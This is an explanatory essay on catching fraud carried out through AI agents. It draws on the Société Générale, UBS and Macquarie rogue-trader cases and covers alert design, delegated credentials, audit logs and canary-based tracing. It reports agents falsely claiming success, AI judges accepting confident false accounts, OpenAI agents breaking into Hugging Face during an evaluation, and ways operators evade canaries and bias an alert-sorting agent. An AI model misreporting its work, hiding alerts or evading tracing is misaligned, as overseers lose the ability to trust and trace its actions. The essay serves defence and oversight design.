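The treasury analyst's false hedge shows why it matters which records the company confirms. Her agent did buy €40 million, so the bank will confirm the purchase if a colleague asks. The false records are the €30 million of supplier bills, which balance the surplus euros just as Kerviel's fictitious sales balanced his real futures. The colleague therefore has to ask the suppliers what they are owed. If the analyst has used a placeholder such as "supplier to be confirmed", the colleague should treat those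 bills as nonexistent until somebody names a supplier who will confirm them.

Confirming a record with the other party doesn't always work, because that party may be slow to answer or may be colluding with the employee. Some records, such as a sales forecast or an estimate of what a building is worth, have no other party. Kerviel preferred entries that no outsider could confirm, and a fraudster with an agent would have the same reason to prefer them. A company can still require someone other than the agent's principal to approve a forecast, and can later compare the forecast with what happened.

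An AI model that judges whether the work was done by reading only the agent's account has no outside fact to test that account against. Advani tested five models in this role with several sets of instructions. The best score was 0.65, which means that, given one real success and one false one, the judge would rate the false one as more suspicious about 65 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The judges tended to accept accounts that ended with a confident statement. A simple program trained on the wording of earlier cases scored 0.83, so it would be useful for deciding which cases to check first. Newer models may be better judges, but they would have the same limitation if they read only the agent's account.

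### Keeping the record and reading it

One common design for an append-only log attaches to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it. If somebody alters an old entry, its code no longer matches, and neither do the codes after it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all of them, so somebody else has to keep a copy of the latest code. It is simpler to send each entry, as it is written, to a system where neither the agent nor its principal can edit anything.

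The software that runs the agent's tools should write the entries, since the agent may leave things out. Smyth and colleagues could catch the false reports only because they had a separate record of which files each agent had opened.

But an append-only log preserves false entries along with true ones. If the analyst's agent enters €30 million of invented bills, the log will correctly record that it entered them. The bank cases also suggest that keeping records isn't the main difficulty. Société Générale's inspectors compiled their list of 947 fictitious trades largely from trades that Kerviel had cancelled, so the bank had kept the evidence. Macquarie's system had also stored all 9,269 of Klein's cancellations and amendments. A permanent log wouldn't have helped either bank catch its trader unless somebody had looked at it.

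Reviewing cancelled and amended actions is therefore the cheapest improvement for a company that already keeps good logs. It is especially useful against false entries that have to disappear before a payment date or a month-end check. The reviewer should look for entries cancelled shortly before a check and replaced shortly afterwards, and for due dates that keep moving. The reviewer should also count the changes made by each agent and each principal, since Macquarie's supervisors received a long list without totals.

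Agents will make this review harder in one respect, because they retry failed steps and correct their own mistakes. An honest agent may cancel hundreds of entries a week, so the company will need rules that exclude harmless cancellations, as Macquarie had. Before it exempts any type of entry because another control covers it, the company should test that control with a false entry of the same type. At Macquarie, entering one fake trade with a future clearing date would have shown that the reconciliation missed such trades.

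## Alerts that reach no one or are explained away

Checking records does no good unless somebody acts on what the check finds. At both UBS and Société Générale, software and staff noticed signs of the fraud many times before anyone stopped it. An alert, meaning a signal from a system or a person that an action needs review, can fail in five ways:

1. Nobody raises it, because the check doesn't exist or has stopped working.
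2. It goes to the wrong person.
3. A threshold removes it before anyone looks.
4. It arrives among so many false alarms that nobody examines it properly.
5. The suspect explains it away.

Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unfixed or make them worse. If a company lowers its alert threshold, more real alerts get through, but so do more false ones. If alerts go to a manager who has changed jobs, a better detector will only send that manager more alerts.

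### UBS builds an alert system

After Société Générale discovered Jérôme Kerviel's losses in January 2008, UBS looked for similar weaknesses in its own business. According to the FSA's notice on the bank, the July 2008 review found no gap that a rogue trader could systematically exploit for long. But it found that reports on cancelled and amended trades weren't picking up abnormal patterns, that supervisors lacked useful information, and that control staff needed to challenge traders more. It also suggested reviewing exchange-traded funds (ETFs) separately because that business was more complex.

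UBS then introduced software called the Supervisory Control Portal. It drew data from the trading and risk systems, gave supervisors reports on profit and risk, and alerted them to cancelled, amended and late trades. In December 2010 the bank's operational risk staff checked progress and were satisfied that the portal had made supervisors better at spotting abnormal trading, and that training had dealt with the reluctance to challenge traders. They also decided the ETF business didn't need its own review, because internal auditors had recently covered it.

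By then Kweku Adoboli, a trader on the ETF desk in London, had been hiding unauthorized trades for two years. An independent investigation traced his methods back to December 2008, although the amounts were much smaller before the summer of 2011. He bet on share indexes with real futures and hid the risk by recording some real trades late, inventing ETF trades with distant settlement dates, and entering futures trades with another part of the bank but recording only one side of them. The one-sided entries were possible because the software accepted "internal" as a counterparty without requiring him to specify which part of the bank it meant.

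In April 2011 the desk moved to a new division. Its old supervisor had sat near the traders in London, while the new one was in New York. The portal kept sending reports on cancelled, amended and late ETF trades to the old supervisor. According to *UBS trading losses in London* (2012), a summary by the Swiss regulator FINMA, he acknowledged the warnings even though he no longer supervised the desk. That may have been worse than ignoring them, because anyone checking for a supervisor's response would have found one.

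Adoboli lost most of the money on index futures, and the portal's report didn't work for futures until August 26, 2011. From then until UBS discovered the fraud 19 days later, on September 14, the report went only to the traders on the desk, the people it was meant to check. FINMA adds that the bank failed for several months to produce an important control report, possibly the same one, and that nobody noticed.

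Auditors had nearly found this problem. In June 2010 they reported that desk supervisors didn't always get the reports they needed and that compliance staff weren't monitoring how supervisors used the portal. They graded both points medium risk, so neither went to the board's committees, and the auditors could close them after seeing evidence of a fix, without testing it. They closed both. In July 2011 auditors raised a more serious concern about whether the portal received complete data and how it filtered late, cancelled and amended trades before producing alerts. Management had until December 31 to deal with it.

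Somebody could easily have run a proper test by entering and cancelling a dummy futures trade, then asking the supervisor in New York whether he had heard about it.

### The warnings that did arrive

Other warnings reached the right people. Between June 23 and July 15, 2011, the desk four times broke its risk limits, which were $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. On one occasion, according to FINMA, Adoboli told his manager in New York that he had made $6 million from a position of more than $200 million. The manager congratulated him and only later reminded him that he needed permission. On another, Adoboli asked a supervisor to let him hold a position above the overnight limit. Nobody took any specific action over the other two breaches.

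The desk's revenue should also have raised questions. It was $9 million in all of 2010, $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million in the second. Managers expected some growth because they had raised the limits, but revenue grew several times faster than the limits did. The FSA noted that the positions the desk held at the end of each day couldn't account for such profits. Neither the managers nor product control, the team that checked reported profits, asked for a detailed explanation.

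In July and August the reconciliations began to expose the false trades, and Adoboli had an answer each time.

| Date in 2011 | What staff found | How they resolved it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July to August | A one-sided internal trade on the daily reconciliation | A junior employee accepted Adoboli's explanation, and he reversed the position |
| August 8 | Futures that he had recorded late | His supervisor spoke to him and told operations staff that he would deal with the positions that day |
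| August 19 | More one-sided internal futures | He said he had been too busy to enter the ETF trades they stood for. Managers told him in writing that this was unacceptable but didn't investigate properly |
| August 24 | A mismatch of 209 million Swiss francs from the July month-end check | A risk committee concluded that no money was at risk, and he cleared the mismatch a week later |
| During August | Large losses in the trading software | A junior product controller accepted his requests to suspend $1.6 billion of profit and loss |

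A suspension leaves part of a desk's profit or loss out of its results while somebody corrects an error, such as a trade entered at the wrong price. Honest traders need suspensions, but $1.6 billion was about 30 times the desk's revenue for the second quarter. Until August 18, the daily profit report didn't show suspensions separately.

Operations staff saw their job as helping traders to clear breaks, and some middle-office staff hoped to become traders themselves. The ETF desk was also known for producing breaks, so junior employees expected them and didn't pass them on. That was a reasonable way to treat any single break, but it was disastrous when applied to all of them. FINMA found that the bank's control functions never combined what they knew, so nobody was looking at the breaks together.

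### Seventy-four alerts about one trader

Published counts of the alerts about Kerviel differ. The article *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, on the trade website Risk.net, gives 93 and attributes that number to Société Générale's interim report. The table in that report, which the bank published in February 2008 with its *Progress report of the Special Committee*, adds up to 75. The final report, published in May, lists 74.

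The final report also gives the clearest definition of an alert: any email exchange about Kerviel's transactions that involved control staff and revealed an anomaly. One alert could concern several trades. The inspectors found a direct link to the fraud in 39 alerts and an indirect one in 25, where his false trades were among many that had caused the anomaly. They could establish no link in the other ten. The best figure for missed opportunities is therefore 39. One of those alerts came from Kerviel himself, who had written to ask why his brokerage commissions were so high.

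The table groups all 74 by the check that produced them, using the Société Générale inspectors' own explanations.

| Check | Alerts | Why it didn't expose him |
|---|---|---|
| Market risk | 25 | Staff blamed recurring problems with data entry and made sure the figures returned to normal |
| Trading results against the accounts | 13 | Staff accepted his explanations and corrections, even improbable ones, and managers didn't react when told |
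| Trading software against back-office systems | 10 | Staff followed procedure but didn't test his answers |
| Review of account balances | 7 | Staff only had to confirm that internal data explained the balances |
| Details of newly entered trades | 6 | Staff followed procedure but didn't test his answers |
| The bank's books against its subsidiary's | 5 | Staff accepted that he had named the wrong counterparty |
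| Other checks | 8 | Seven led nowhere, and a capital calculation in January 2008 led to the discovery |

The inspectors found only three cases in which staff had broken procedure. Usually an employee saw a mismatch, asked Kerviel about it, waited for him to correct it and confirmed that it was gone. The procedures didn't require employees to verify what he said or inform a manager, and employees rarely did either, even when hundreds of millions of euros were involved. In May 2007, for example, somebody noticed that one of his trades, which was fictitious, was due to mature on a Saturday. Staff treated the mismatch as the problem, so they considered it solved once the trade was cancelled.

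Kerviel would then enter a different kind of trade, which a different team checked. "Our back office is organised in silos, by product," Jean-Pierre Mustier, the head of the investment bank, said in *SG moves on from Kerviel*. The 74 alerts came from a dozen kinds of check over 20 months, or fewer than four a month across the whole bank. Most people who questioned Kerviel can't have known how many others had. The bank later began to combine alerts from its different back offices.

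When staff wanted proof, Kerviel sometimes forged it. The inspectors identified seven fake emails that he had passed on as messages from other banks. Four contained visible oddities, such as a signature that differed from the sender's usual one. The bank's email archive had no trace of any of the seven original messages, so searching it could have exposed all of them, but no one had been instructed to do so.

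### Why the last alert worked

The alert that finally caught Kerviel was the second about the same eight trades. The first came on January 7, 2008, when the risk department's software calculated an exposure of €2.3 billion to a single outside firm, so high that staff suspected a mistake. The next day an employee asked Kerviel about it. He replied, "this materializes the give up of puts made late", and promised to rebook the trades. The employee later admitted not understanding this explanation. Kerviel cancelled the trades on January 9, which removed the exposure, and on January 10 the risk department considered the matter closed.

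However, the accounting department had received a copy of the data on January 8, the day before Kerviel cancelled the eight trades, and cancelling them didn't remove them from that copy. The department used the copy to calculate how much capital the bank had to hold, and on January 15 the trades made the result far too high.

The people who followed up this alert were also less willing to accept explanations they didn't understand. One employee didn't understand Kerviel's answer and went to a manager. Another spoke to Kerviel by phone several times without getting any further. On January 16 the middle office assured colleagues that it had already received confirmations, which could have ended the matter. The employee who had asked that day for an investigation of the enormous amounts later called his own email "an excess of zealousness". But staff kept asking, and on January 17 they told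 Kerviel to provide a signed contract or another document approved by the bank's lawyers.

### The exchange asks questions

Two months earlier, Eurex, the German exchange where Kerviel bought many of his futures, had written to Société Générale about him. This should have been harder to explain away, since Eurex had its own records. The *Jugement* (2010) of the Paris Tribunal de grande instance, which convicted him, describes the correspondence.

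In its first letter, dated November 7, 2007, Eurex asked about the strategy behind the bank's large positions in index futures, most of which Kerviel had entered. It also asked why so many of the trades had gone through the broker Fimat. The bank's compliance officer immediately forwarded the letter to Kerviel, who returned two draft replies. On November 20, the bank officially answered that Kerviel used Fimat because his instructions came after the market had closed, and that volatile markets explained the volume.

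Eurex wrote again on November 26, pointing out that the account had bought more than 6,000 futures on the German DAX index, worth nearly €1.2 billion, between three and five in the afternoon on October 19, while the European markets were open. This outside information contradicted Kerviel's explanation, but the bank again relied on him for its answer. Its second reply, on December 10, included a table of the positions that the futures supposedly hedged. Eurex found this reply hardly clearer than the first, and was preparing a third letter in January when the bank discovered the fraud.

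In fairness to the compliance staff, Eurex got the direction of the positions wrong and didn't take up their offer of a conference call. A bank that hedges for its clients can also have good reasons to buy a lot of futures. But a compliance officer could have compared the October 19 purchases with the client trades that Kerviel said they covered, without letting him choose which client trades to list.

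Fimat, which Société Générale owned, also noticed him. In November 2007 it opened an internal inquiry because one of its desks was earning much more than before. The inquiry recommended talking to Société Générale about the growth in the bank's orders. Fimat's managers thought that was premature while the inquiry was still open, and it was unfinished when the fraud came out.

### A score of 20

A good detector achieves little if its alerts fall below the threshold for review. In June 2026, America's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the broker Merrill Lynch $7.5 million in such a case. Merrill settled without admitting the findings. The case concerned suspicious transactions by customers, which brokers must report to the Treasury, rather than misconduct by employees.

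Merrill relied on software run by its parent, Bank of America. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated* (2026), the software gathered related alerts into groups and gave each group a risk score. Investigators looked only at groups that scored 20 or more. The software retired alerts in the other groups uninvestigated after 13 months if nothing new had raised the score.

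Nobody can investigate everything, so a threshold is reasonable, and the bank tested this one properly. It regularly sampled groups that scored below 20 and estimated how many would have led to a report. From at least April 2020, the samples showed that some kinds of low-scoring groups would often have led to one, in some cases more often than groups the bank did investigate. Bank of America and Merrill didn't lower the threshold until December 2023. Merrill then filed numerous reports on transactions it had previously passed over.

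Merrill had made a cruder mistake before. The SEC (2023) found that for about a decade the group had used a $25,000 threshold for reporting suspicious transactions, instead of the required $5,000. FINRA, which regulates American brokers, counted nearly 1,500 missing reports. A company could catch that error by comparing the setting with the rule. Finding the problem with the score of 20, however, required sampling, and fixing it required someone with the authority to act on the samples.

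Anyone who knows an alert's threshold can also avoid triggering it. Travis Klein of Macquarie asked for the figure at which staff would question backdated trades, and stayed below it.

### One real alert in a hundred

Lowering every threshold would mostly add false alerts, because fraud is rare. Suppose a company's AI agents carry out 10,000 actions a day, one of which is a deliberate false entry. A detector that always catches the false entry and wrongly flags only 1 percent of honest actions would still produce about 100 false alerts a day and one real one.

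In general, if b is the share of actions that are false, s the share of false actions that the detector catches, and f the share of honest actions that it flags, then the share of alerts that are real is:

b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

Here b is 0.0001, s is 1 and f is 0.01, which gives about 0.0099, or 1 percent. An employee who closed every alert without reading it would therefore be right about 99 percent of the time. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs almost 17 hours of work a day, or more than two full-time employees, to find one false entry.

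A lower false-alarm rate makes an enormous difference.

| Honest actions flagged | False alerts a day | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% |

The table's figures hold only if the detector still catches every false entry, which is optimistic. A company usually reduces false alarms by making the detector less sensitive. If the detector flagged only 0.1 percent of honest actions but missed half of the false entries, about 5 percent of alerts would be real.

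After the Kerviel fraud, Société Générale's inspectors searched the trading business for others who had used his techniques or who had an unusual number of warning signs. They examined 315 employees and found that none had used his methods, which gives an idea of how rare real cases are.

Surveillance can fail even without a clever fraudster when too few qualified people have to review too many alerts. The law firm McGuireWoods' *SEC and FinCEN Hit Broker Dealer for Sweeping AML Compliance Failures* (2026) describes a broker whose poorly trained staff were responsible for more than 100 different surveillance reports. The broker failed to report suspicious activity at least 160 times. Its other controls were also poor, so the workload may not have been the main cause.

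Counting alerts by person is a better way for a company to find repeated fraud than reading every alert. Suppose 200 employees each direct 50 of the 10,000 daily actions. In 20 working days, each would collect about ten false alerts. An employee who also made one false entry a day would have about 30 alerts if the detector caught them all. If false alarms fell at random, fewer than one honest employee in a million would have that many. Even if the detector caught only half of the false entries, the dishonest employee would have about 20 alerts, and on average fewer than one of the honest employees would reach that number.

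False alarms don't fall at random. Careless people set off more of them, and so do people with complicated jobs, as everyone at UBS believed the ETF traders had, so it's fairer to compare an employee's alert count with those of others who do the same work and with the employee's own past. Counting alerts won't catch someone who makes a single large false entry, but it would have suited Kerviel's case, because the 39 alerts directly linked to his fraud were scattered among several teams.

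### Who gets an agent's alerts

The simplest design is for an AI agent to report anything odd to the user it is working for. This helps an honest user catch a mistake, but it fails when the user is dishonest, just as UBS's futures report failed because it went only to the traders. Asking the user to confirm an unusual order has the same weakness, because a dishonest user can confirm it. Even honest users dismiss such messages, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022 after mistyping an order.

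Alerts about an agent should therefore go to someone its principal doesn't supervise and can't replace as the recipient. They should be addressed to a job rather than a named person, and the software should look up who currently holds that job. UBS lost track of who should receive its alerts after reorganizing a single desk. A company with hundreds of agents will reassign some of them every week, and if the person who set up an agent moves to another department, the agent's alerts may follow them there.

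The principal also shouldn't control what triggers an alert. If an employee can edit the threshold in a settings file, she can raise it from €1 million to €50 million, have the agent place an order, and then change it back. Someone else should have to approve each change, and the system should record the old and new values.

Many companies will want a second agent to sort the alerts, which is sensible with 100 false ones a day. But an agent that decides which alerts a person sees can hide alerts just as a threshold can, and so can whoever writes its instructions. If the analyst's department runs the sorting agent, she could add a line to its instructions saying that supplier bills often arrive late at the end of a quarter. That might be true, but the line would be enough to hide the alert that mattered.

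Agents also make explanations easier to produce. Kerviel had to think of an answer for each person who questioned him, and sometimes forge a document to support it. An employee with an agent could have it write a detailed, consistent answer to every query within seconds, with matching paperwork. Reviewers who already tended to accept explanations they didn't understand would receive many more, and they would be better written. An agent that sorts alerts may do no better, since AI judges in Advani's tests tended to accept accounts that ended confidently.

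It is safer to let the sorting agent combine related alerts, rank them and collect outside records, but not to let it close any alert based on what the person under review has written. A reviewer can then check a random sample of the alerts it ranked lowest, as Bank of America did with its low scores. If the sample turns up real cases, the company has to change the ranking, a step Bank of America put off for more than three years.

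### Closing an alert, and testing the path

At UBS and Société Générale, the trader could close most of the failed alerts himself by giving an explanation or cancelling the entry. An alert should stay open until someone else has evidence that the trader didn't supply. The reviewer can use the trader's explanation to decide where to look, but a promise to fix the entry isn't evidence, and neither is the mismatch disappearing. The system should save a copy of the relevant records when it raises the alert, so that nobody can hide the problem by changing them later.

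Nobody can telephone a supplier about 101 alerts a day, but software with its own access to the bank's data could settle most of them overnight. If it dealt with 90, the remaining 11 would take a person under two hours at ten minutes each. Some would take much longer, but a company could accept weaker evidence for small, isolated amounts and insist on outside confirmation for large or repeated ones. It should also tell staff in writing to leave an alert open and pass it to someone more senior if they don't understand an answer. An employee at Société Générale did this in January 2008 and achieved more than all the people who had accepted an explanation the year before.

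The company can use planted cases to test its alerts and how reviewers handle them. Somebody outside the reviewing team has an agent enter a harmless false record, such as a bill from an invented supplier with payment blocked, then checks whether the system raises an alert, whether it reaches the right person, and whether that person reads it. The tester then offers a plausible but false explanation and sees whether the reviewer closes the alert. UBS's auditors could have found most of the portal's faults this way in an afternoon.

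One planted case that arrives doesn't prove much, because it would get through 95 percent of the time even if the path lost 5 percent of alerts. The chance that 60 in a row would get through such a path is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5 percent, so a company whose last 60 planted cases all arrived can be fairly confident that it loses fewer than one in 20 alerts of that kind. The company can spread the 60 cases over a few months. It should repeat the test whenever an agent, a supervisor or a data feed changes, because at UBS reports went to the wrong person after a single change of supervisor.

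In the treasury example, the system compares the agent's purchases of €40 million with the purchasing department's €10 million of bills and raises an alert. The alert goes to the analyst's colleague in accounting, with a copy of that morning's ledger. If it went to the analyst, she could reply that the other bills are late, and her agent could draft a convincing note to support her. She may still offer that explanation or delete the invented bills, but neither closes the alert. The colleague asks the suppliers what they are owed, and they report €10 million.

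## Tracing an agent's action to a person

A company that has found a false record still has to find out who was behind it. Financial regulators faced a similar problem when software began to choose trades. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), which applied from January 2018, requires investment firms to identify the person or computer algorithm responsible for each trade they report to the authorities. Article 8 covers the decision to buy or sell, and Article 9 covers the decision about how to carry out the trade, for example on which exchange. The European Commission reasoned that any of these people or algorithms could be responsible for market abuse.

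The report identifies a person by a national identifier or, if none is available, a code built from their date of birth and the first five letters of each name. The firm assigns each algorithm a code, which must be unique to one set of software or one trading strategy and can't be reused later. If several people made an investment decision, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. It does the same when a person and an algorithm carried out a trade together. Article 8 has no such rule for an investment decision that a person and an algorithm made together, but the European Union (2025) included one in its record-keeping rules for crypto firms.

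Britain kept both articles when it left the EU and will replace them with its own rules on April 3, 2028. The FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026) cuts the number of fields in a report from 65 to 52 but keeps the duty to identify the responsible person or algorithm. It makes an exception for exchanges and other trading venues, which report trades for firms, many of them foreign, that don't report their own. If a human made the decision, the venue can enter the code NPEX, which shows only that the decision-maker was human. Venues must still identify algorithms.

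These reports would not have exposed Jérôme Kerviel. His bank and the Eurex exchange already knew who had bought the real futures, and the fictitious trades never took place, so there was nothing to report. In the bank cases, investigators rarely had trouble identifying the trader once they knew about the trades, but tracing an agent's action to a person is much harder.

The reports also allow only one name for each decision, so a firm that names the algorithm leaves out the person who instructed it. And a trader can change what an agent does by rewriting a sentence in its instructions, without touching its software. If the firm doesn't count that as a new strategy, the agent keeps its old identifying code, and the reports don't show the change.

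### Why agents break the chain

Most companies connect agents to systems that expect one person behind each login. These systems often log an agent's request as if the user had made it, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. If the treasury analyst's agent works through her account, the ledger shows her name both on entries she typed and on entries the agent made while she was asleep. She could then blame the agent for her own entries, and she would also have trouble proving that a mistake really was the agent's.

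Giving the agents a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person, solves only part of the problem. If five employees' agents share the account, the ledger shows that one of the agents made an entry, but not which agent it was or which employee it was working for.

Older software can cause the same problem even if every agent has its own identity, because it may accept only a simple access key. South suggests putting a gateway in front of such software to check the agent's detailed credential and exchange it for the key. The ledger then records only the key, and the names appear only in the gateway's log. The company should give each request a number that appears in both the ledger and the log, so that an investigator doesn't have to match thousands of entries by their times.

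An agent can also serve several people at once. Suppose the analyst asks a shared agent for better currency results, her manager tells it to finish before the end of the month, and a colleague uploads a forecast of supplier bills. The agent then buys €40 million, a purchase that all three contributed to but none of them asked for. South found no widely used protocol for agents that serve a team, because the main login standards were designed for individual users.

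Some agents avoid these systems by operating a web browser as a person would. They click the same buttons in the same logged-in window, so the website may have no separate credential to record.

### A credential with two names

The remedy South recommends is delegation, in which the agent shows that it is acting for the analyst instead of appearing to be her. The usual basis is OAuth, a standard that lets software use part of someone's account without having the password. In the treasury it could work like this:

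1. The analyst logs in through the company's login system, and her agent separately proves its own identity.
2. The login system issues a token, a short signed file that the agent attaches to its requests. The token names both the analyst and the agent, and limits what the agent may do and for how long.
3. If the agent passes part of the job to a sub-agent, the login system issues a new token that adds the sub-agent's name and grants no more authority than the first.
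4. The trading platform checks the token before it accepts an order, and logs all the names with the order.

An invented token for a sub-agent might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "analyst-417",
  "act": {
    "sub": "order-agent-09",
    "act": { "sub": "treasury-agent-02" }
  },
  "scope": "buy-eur max-10000000",
  "iat": 1796634000,
  "exp": 1796637600
}
```

The first "sub", short for subject, is the analyst, whose authority the agents are using. The "act" claim, short for actor, names the agent now using that authority, and the "act" nested inside it names the agent that delegated the job. The scope allows purchases of up to €10 million. The last two numbers are the issue and expiry times in seconds, 3,600 apart, so the token lasts an hour. The login system's signature covers the whole file, so an agent that changed 10 million to 40 million would invalidate it.

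Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules while agents run, uses "authority intersection" to keep authority from growing as agents delegate. In its simplest form:

sub-agent's authority = parent's authority ∩ authority the sub-agent's own job allows

The symbol ∩ means the permissions that the two sets share. Suppose the treasury agent may read the ledger and buy up to €10 million within the hour, while the order agent's job allows purchases of up to €50 million but no access to the ledger. The order agent can then buy up to €10 million within the hour and can't read the ledger.

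This rule has a loophole if the login system applies it to each sub-agent separately. The treasury agent could create four order agents, each with a valid token for €10 million, and together they could buy €40 million. To prevent this, the platform has to link all four tokens to the same grant and keep one running total for them.

Besanson also proposes a trace tree, which records each delegation as a branch so that an investigator can follow any action back to its origin. In a simulated purchasing task, the design allowed no violations of hard rules when its checks were exact. That result concerns blocking forbidden actions and gives little evidence of how well the trace would work in a real company with old software and shared accounts.

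Delegated credentials work best inside a single company, which can make all its systems use the same login service. South wrote in October 2025 that chains of agents lacked a clear way to narrow authority at each step, and that vendors' identity systems for agents worked together only to a limited extent. Reid and colleagues found in August 2026 that a company still loses direct control over safeguards once its agents deal with other organizations' agents. If the analyst's agent hires an outside agent to place the order, the company may never see the rest of the chain.

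### What a signature proves

A person may still disown the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) calls this repudiation and proposes a signed delegation that ties an agent to a human for a limited time. With that signature on file, the analyst could hardly deny that the agent was working for her that morning, but it wouldn't show that she asked for this particular purchase. She could also say that somebody had stolen her login, and the paper doesn't cover stolen employee credentials.

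A separate approval for each risky action is better evidence. The login system can send the analyst's phone a message that describes the order and wait for her to accept or refuse it. Her approval makes it harder for her to say later that she knew nothing about the order, though it still isn't an independent check.

The more approval requests she gets, the more plausibly she can deny having read a particular one. South warns that users may face thousands of requests and approve them by reflex. If she approved 200 that day, she can plausibly say she didn't read the one for €30 million, but that excuse is weak if it was the only request that week. A company that wants approvals to count as evidence should therefore ask for few of them and state the amount and purpose in each request.

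### Measuring how much of the chain survives

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure whether a company could trace its agents' actions along a chain that may run from a user, through an agent and its tools, to an outside service. Three of these measures matter most here.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Attribution Completeness | The share of actions for which the record gives the full chain of responsibility |
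| Attribution Chain Depth | The average length of the chain that an auditor can recover |
| Integrity Strength | A score from 0 to 3 for how well the record resists tampering |

Suppose the treasury's agents carry out 1,000 actions in a month, and each full chain has four names: the analyst, her agent, the sub-agent and the trading platform. The log has all four names for 900 actions but only the last two for the other 100. Attribution Completeness is 900/1,000, or 90 percent. Attribution Chain Depth, if we count each name as one, is

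(900 × 4 + 100 × 2) / 1,000 = 3.8

One hundred actions lead to no human even though the depth is 3.8 out of 4, so completeness is the more useful number for catching a person who hides behind an agent. Even 90 percent completeness may be poor if she can choose which actions fall into the other 10 percent, for example by using the one old system that accepts a shared key. A score of 100 percent would still not rule out a borrowed login, which produces a complete chain that starts with the wrong person.

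Integrity Strength is 0 if anyone can change the record unnoticed, 1 if nobody can delete or reorder entries, and 2 if each entry also carries a code that depends on the one before, as in the logs described earlier. It is 3 if the record also has a digital signature that an outsider can verify without relying on the company's systems. Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed offered records that reveal tampering. An auditor cannot tell from any of these levels whether an entry was true when someone wrote it.

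They also prove that if none of the relevant entries contains a piece of information needed to decide whether an action broke a rule, nobody can decide from the record, however many entries there are. For example, a company may forbid purchases above €10 million without a manager's approval. If the log has no field for the approval, it won't show whether the analyst's agent had it, even if every entry is perfectly preserved.

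Delay is a weak excuse for not keeping such records. In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. The researchers could partly reconstruct who was responsible when the usual logs were missing, but a dishonest employee can dispute a partial reconstruction much more easily than a complete record.

### Two investigations that had to meet

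A victim outside the company sees none of these tokens. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct what the agents had done. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in an evaluation it was running. According to Chocron and colleagues, the attack was traced to its source only when the two investigations connected. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to step in.

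OpenAI ran both those agents and their model, and nobody there was using the agents to hide unauthorized actions. A deliberate offender would be harder to trace, because the victim would first have to work out which company hosted the model, and that company would then have to identify one customer among many.

The victim and the model company see different things, a split that Chocron and colleagues call the observability gap. They concede that ordinary investigators can bridge the gap in a single case by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders, but they worry that agents will cause more incidents than investigators can handle one at a time. Police would probably find time to investigate a loss as large as Barings', so a faster method would matter most for the many smaller harms that nobody investigates now.

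### The canary protocol

The method relies on canaries, which are distinctive pieces of content that an investigator places where the agent will read them. Suppose an agent sends a supplier fake invoices and answers the replies. The supplier reports the invoices to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.

The authority answers one of the agent's messages and includes an invented reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19. The agent passes the message to its model to write its next reply, so the code ends up in the model company's log. The authority notes when the agent read the message, say 10:02, and asks each participating model company to search its sessions from 10:00 to 10:04. The company that finds the code in its log identifies the session and the account. It can suspend the account or give the account holder's name to investigators who have the legal power to demand it.

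If the authority can't write to the agent, it has to guess where the agent will go next. It might leave a file with an unusual name on a server that the agent is likely to search, and set the server to record when something opens the file. Hugging Face could have tried this during the attack. It would have worked only if OpenAI had searched its own evaluations as well as its customers' accounts.

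An operator who knows about the method can have software rewrite everything before it reaches the model, which destroys an exact code. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries, which depend on the meaning or style of the content. The authority might write as an angry customer who keeps returning to one topic. Because many customers are angry, it secretly picks a combination of properties and asks the model company for sessions that contain most of them. In the tests on conversations, the researchers had 30 properties to choose from, which gives 142,506 possible combinations of five, although a combination is less distinctive when three matches out of five are enough.

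### How well it worked

Exact codes worked almost perfectly when nobody filtered them out. The researchers recovered every code they put into a conversation or into a server response that a hacking agent read. Ordinary web software sometimes removed codes before they reached the model, and codes in visible text were more likely to get through than codes in hidden data.

A trained program had to detect the semantic canaries, and it makes mistakes. The table shows results with five secret properties. A rephrasing operator rewrites everything without knowing which properties are possible, while a targeting operator knows the full list and rewrites each property they find.

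| What the agent read | Matches required | Found, no evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Pages in hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeting nearly defeated the method in conversations, but with nine secret properties instead of five, the researchers still found 84.7 percent of the targeted conversations. The rewriting also more than doubled the length of the messages and removed over a quarter of their names and numbers, a loss that would make an agent bad at fraud.

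The operator could instead discard any message with too many suspicious properties. But ordinary messages have these properties too, and the operator doesn't know which combination is secret. At one strict setting, an agent would have had to ignore 84 percent of its unmarked conversations to be safe.

If 10,000 conversations are active during the search window, a wrong-match rate of 1.5 percent means the search returns about 150 innocent conversations along with the guilty one. The authority could repeat the test on the same agent with a new secret combination. If wrong matches were independent, about two innocent accounts would match both times, and probably none would match three times. The guilty account would match all three times with probability 0.964³, or about 90 percent. But wrong matches may well be correlated, because a customer whose conversations are long or unusual could match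 repeatedly.

The tests were also easier than real life in some respects. A language model wrote the conversations, and the false-match rate for the hacking exercises comes from only 150 sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have helped the detector. These results are good evidence that the idea can work, but they are too weak to justify suspending an account over one semantic match. A match on an exact random code is far stronger evidence, since nobody else is likely to have received that code.

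### Where tracing stops

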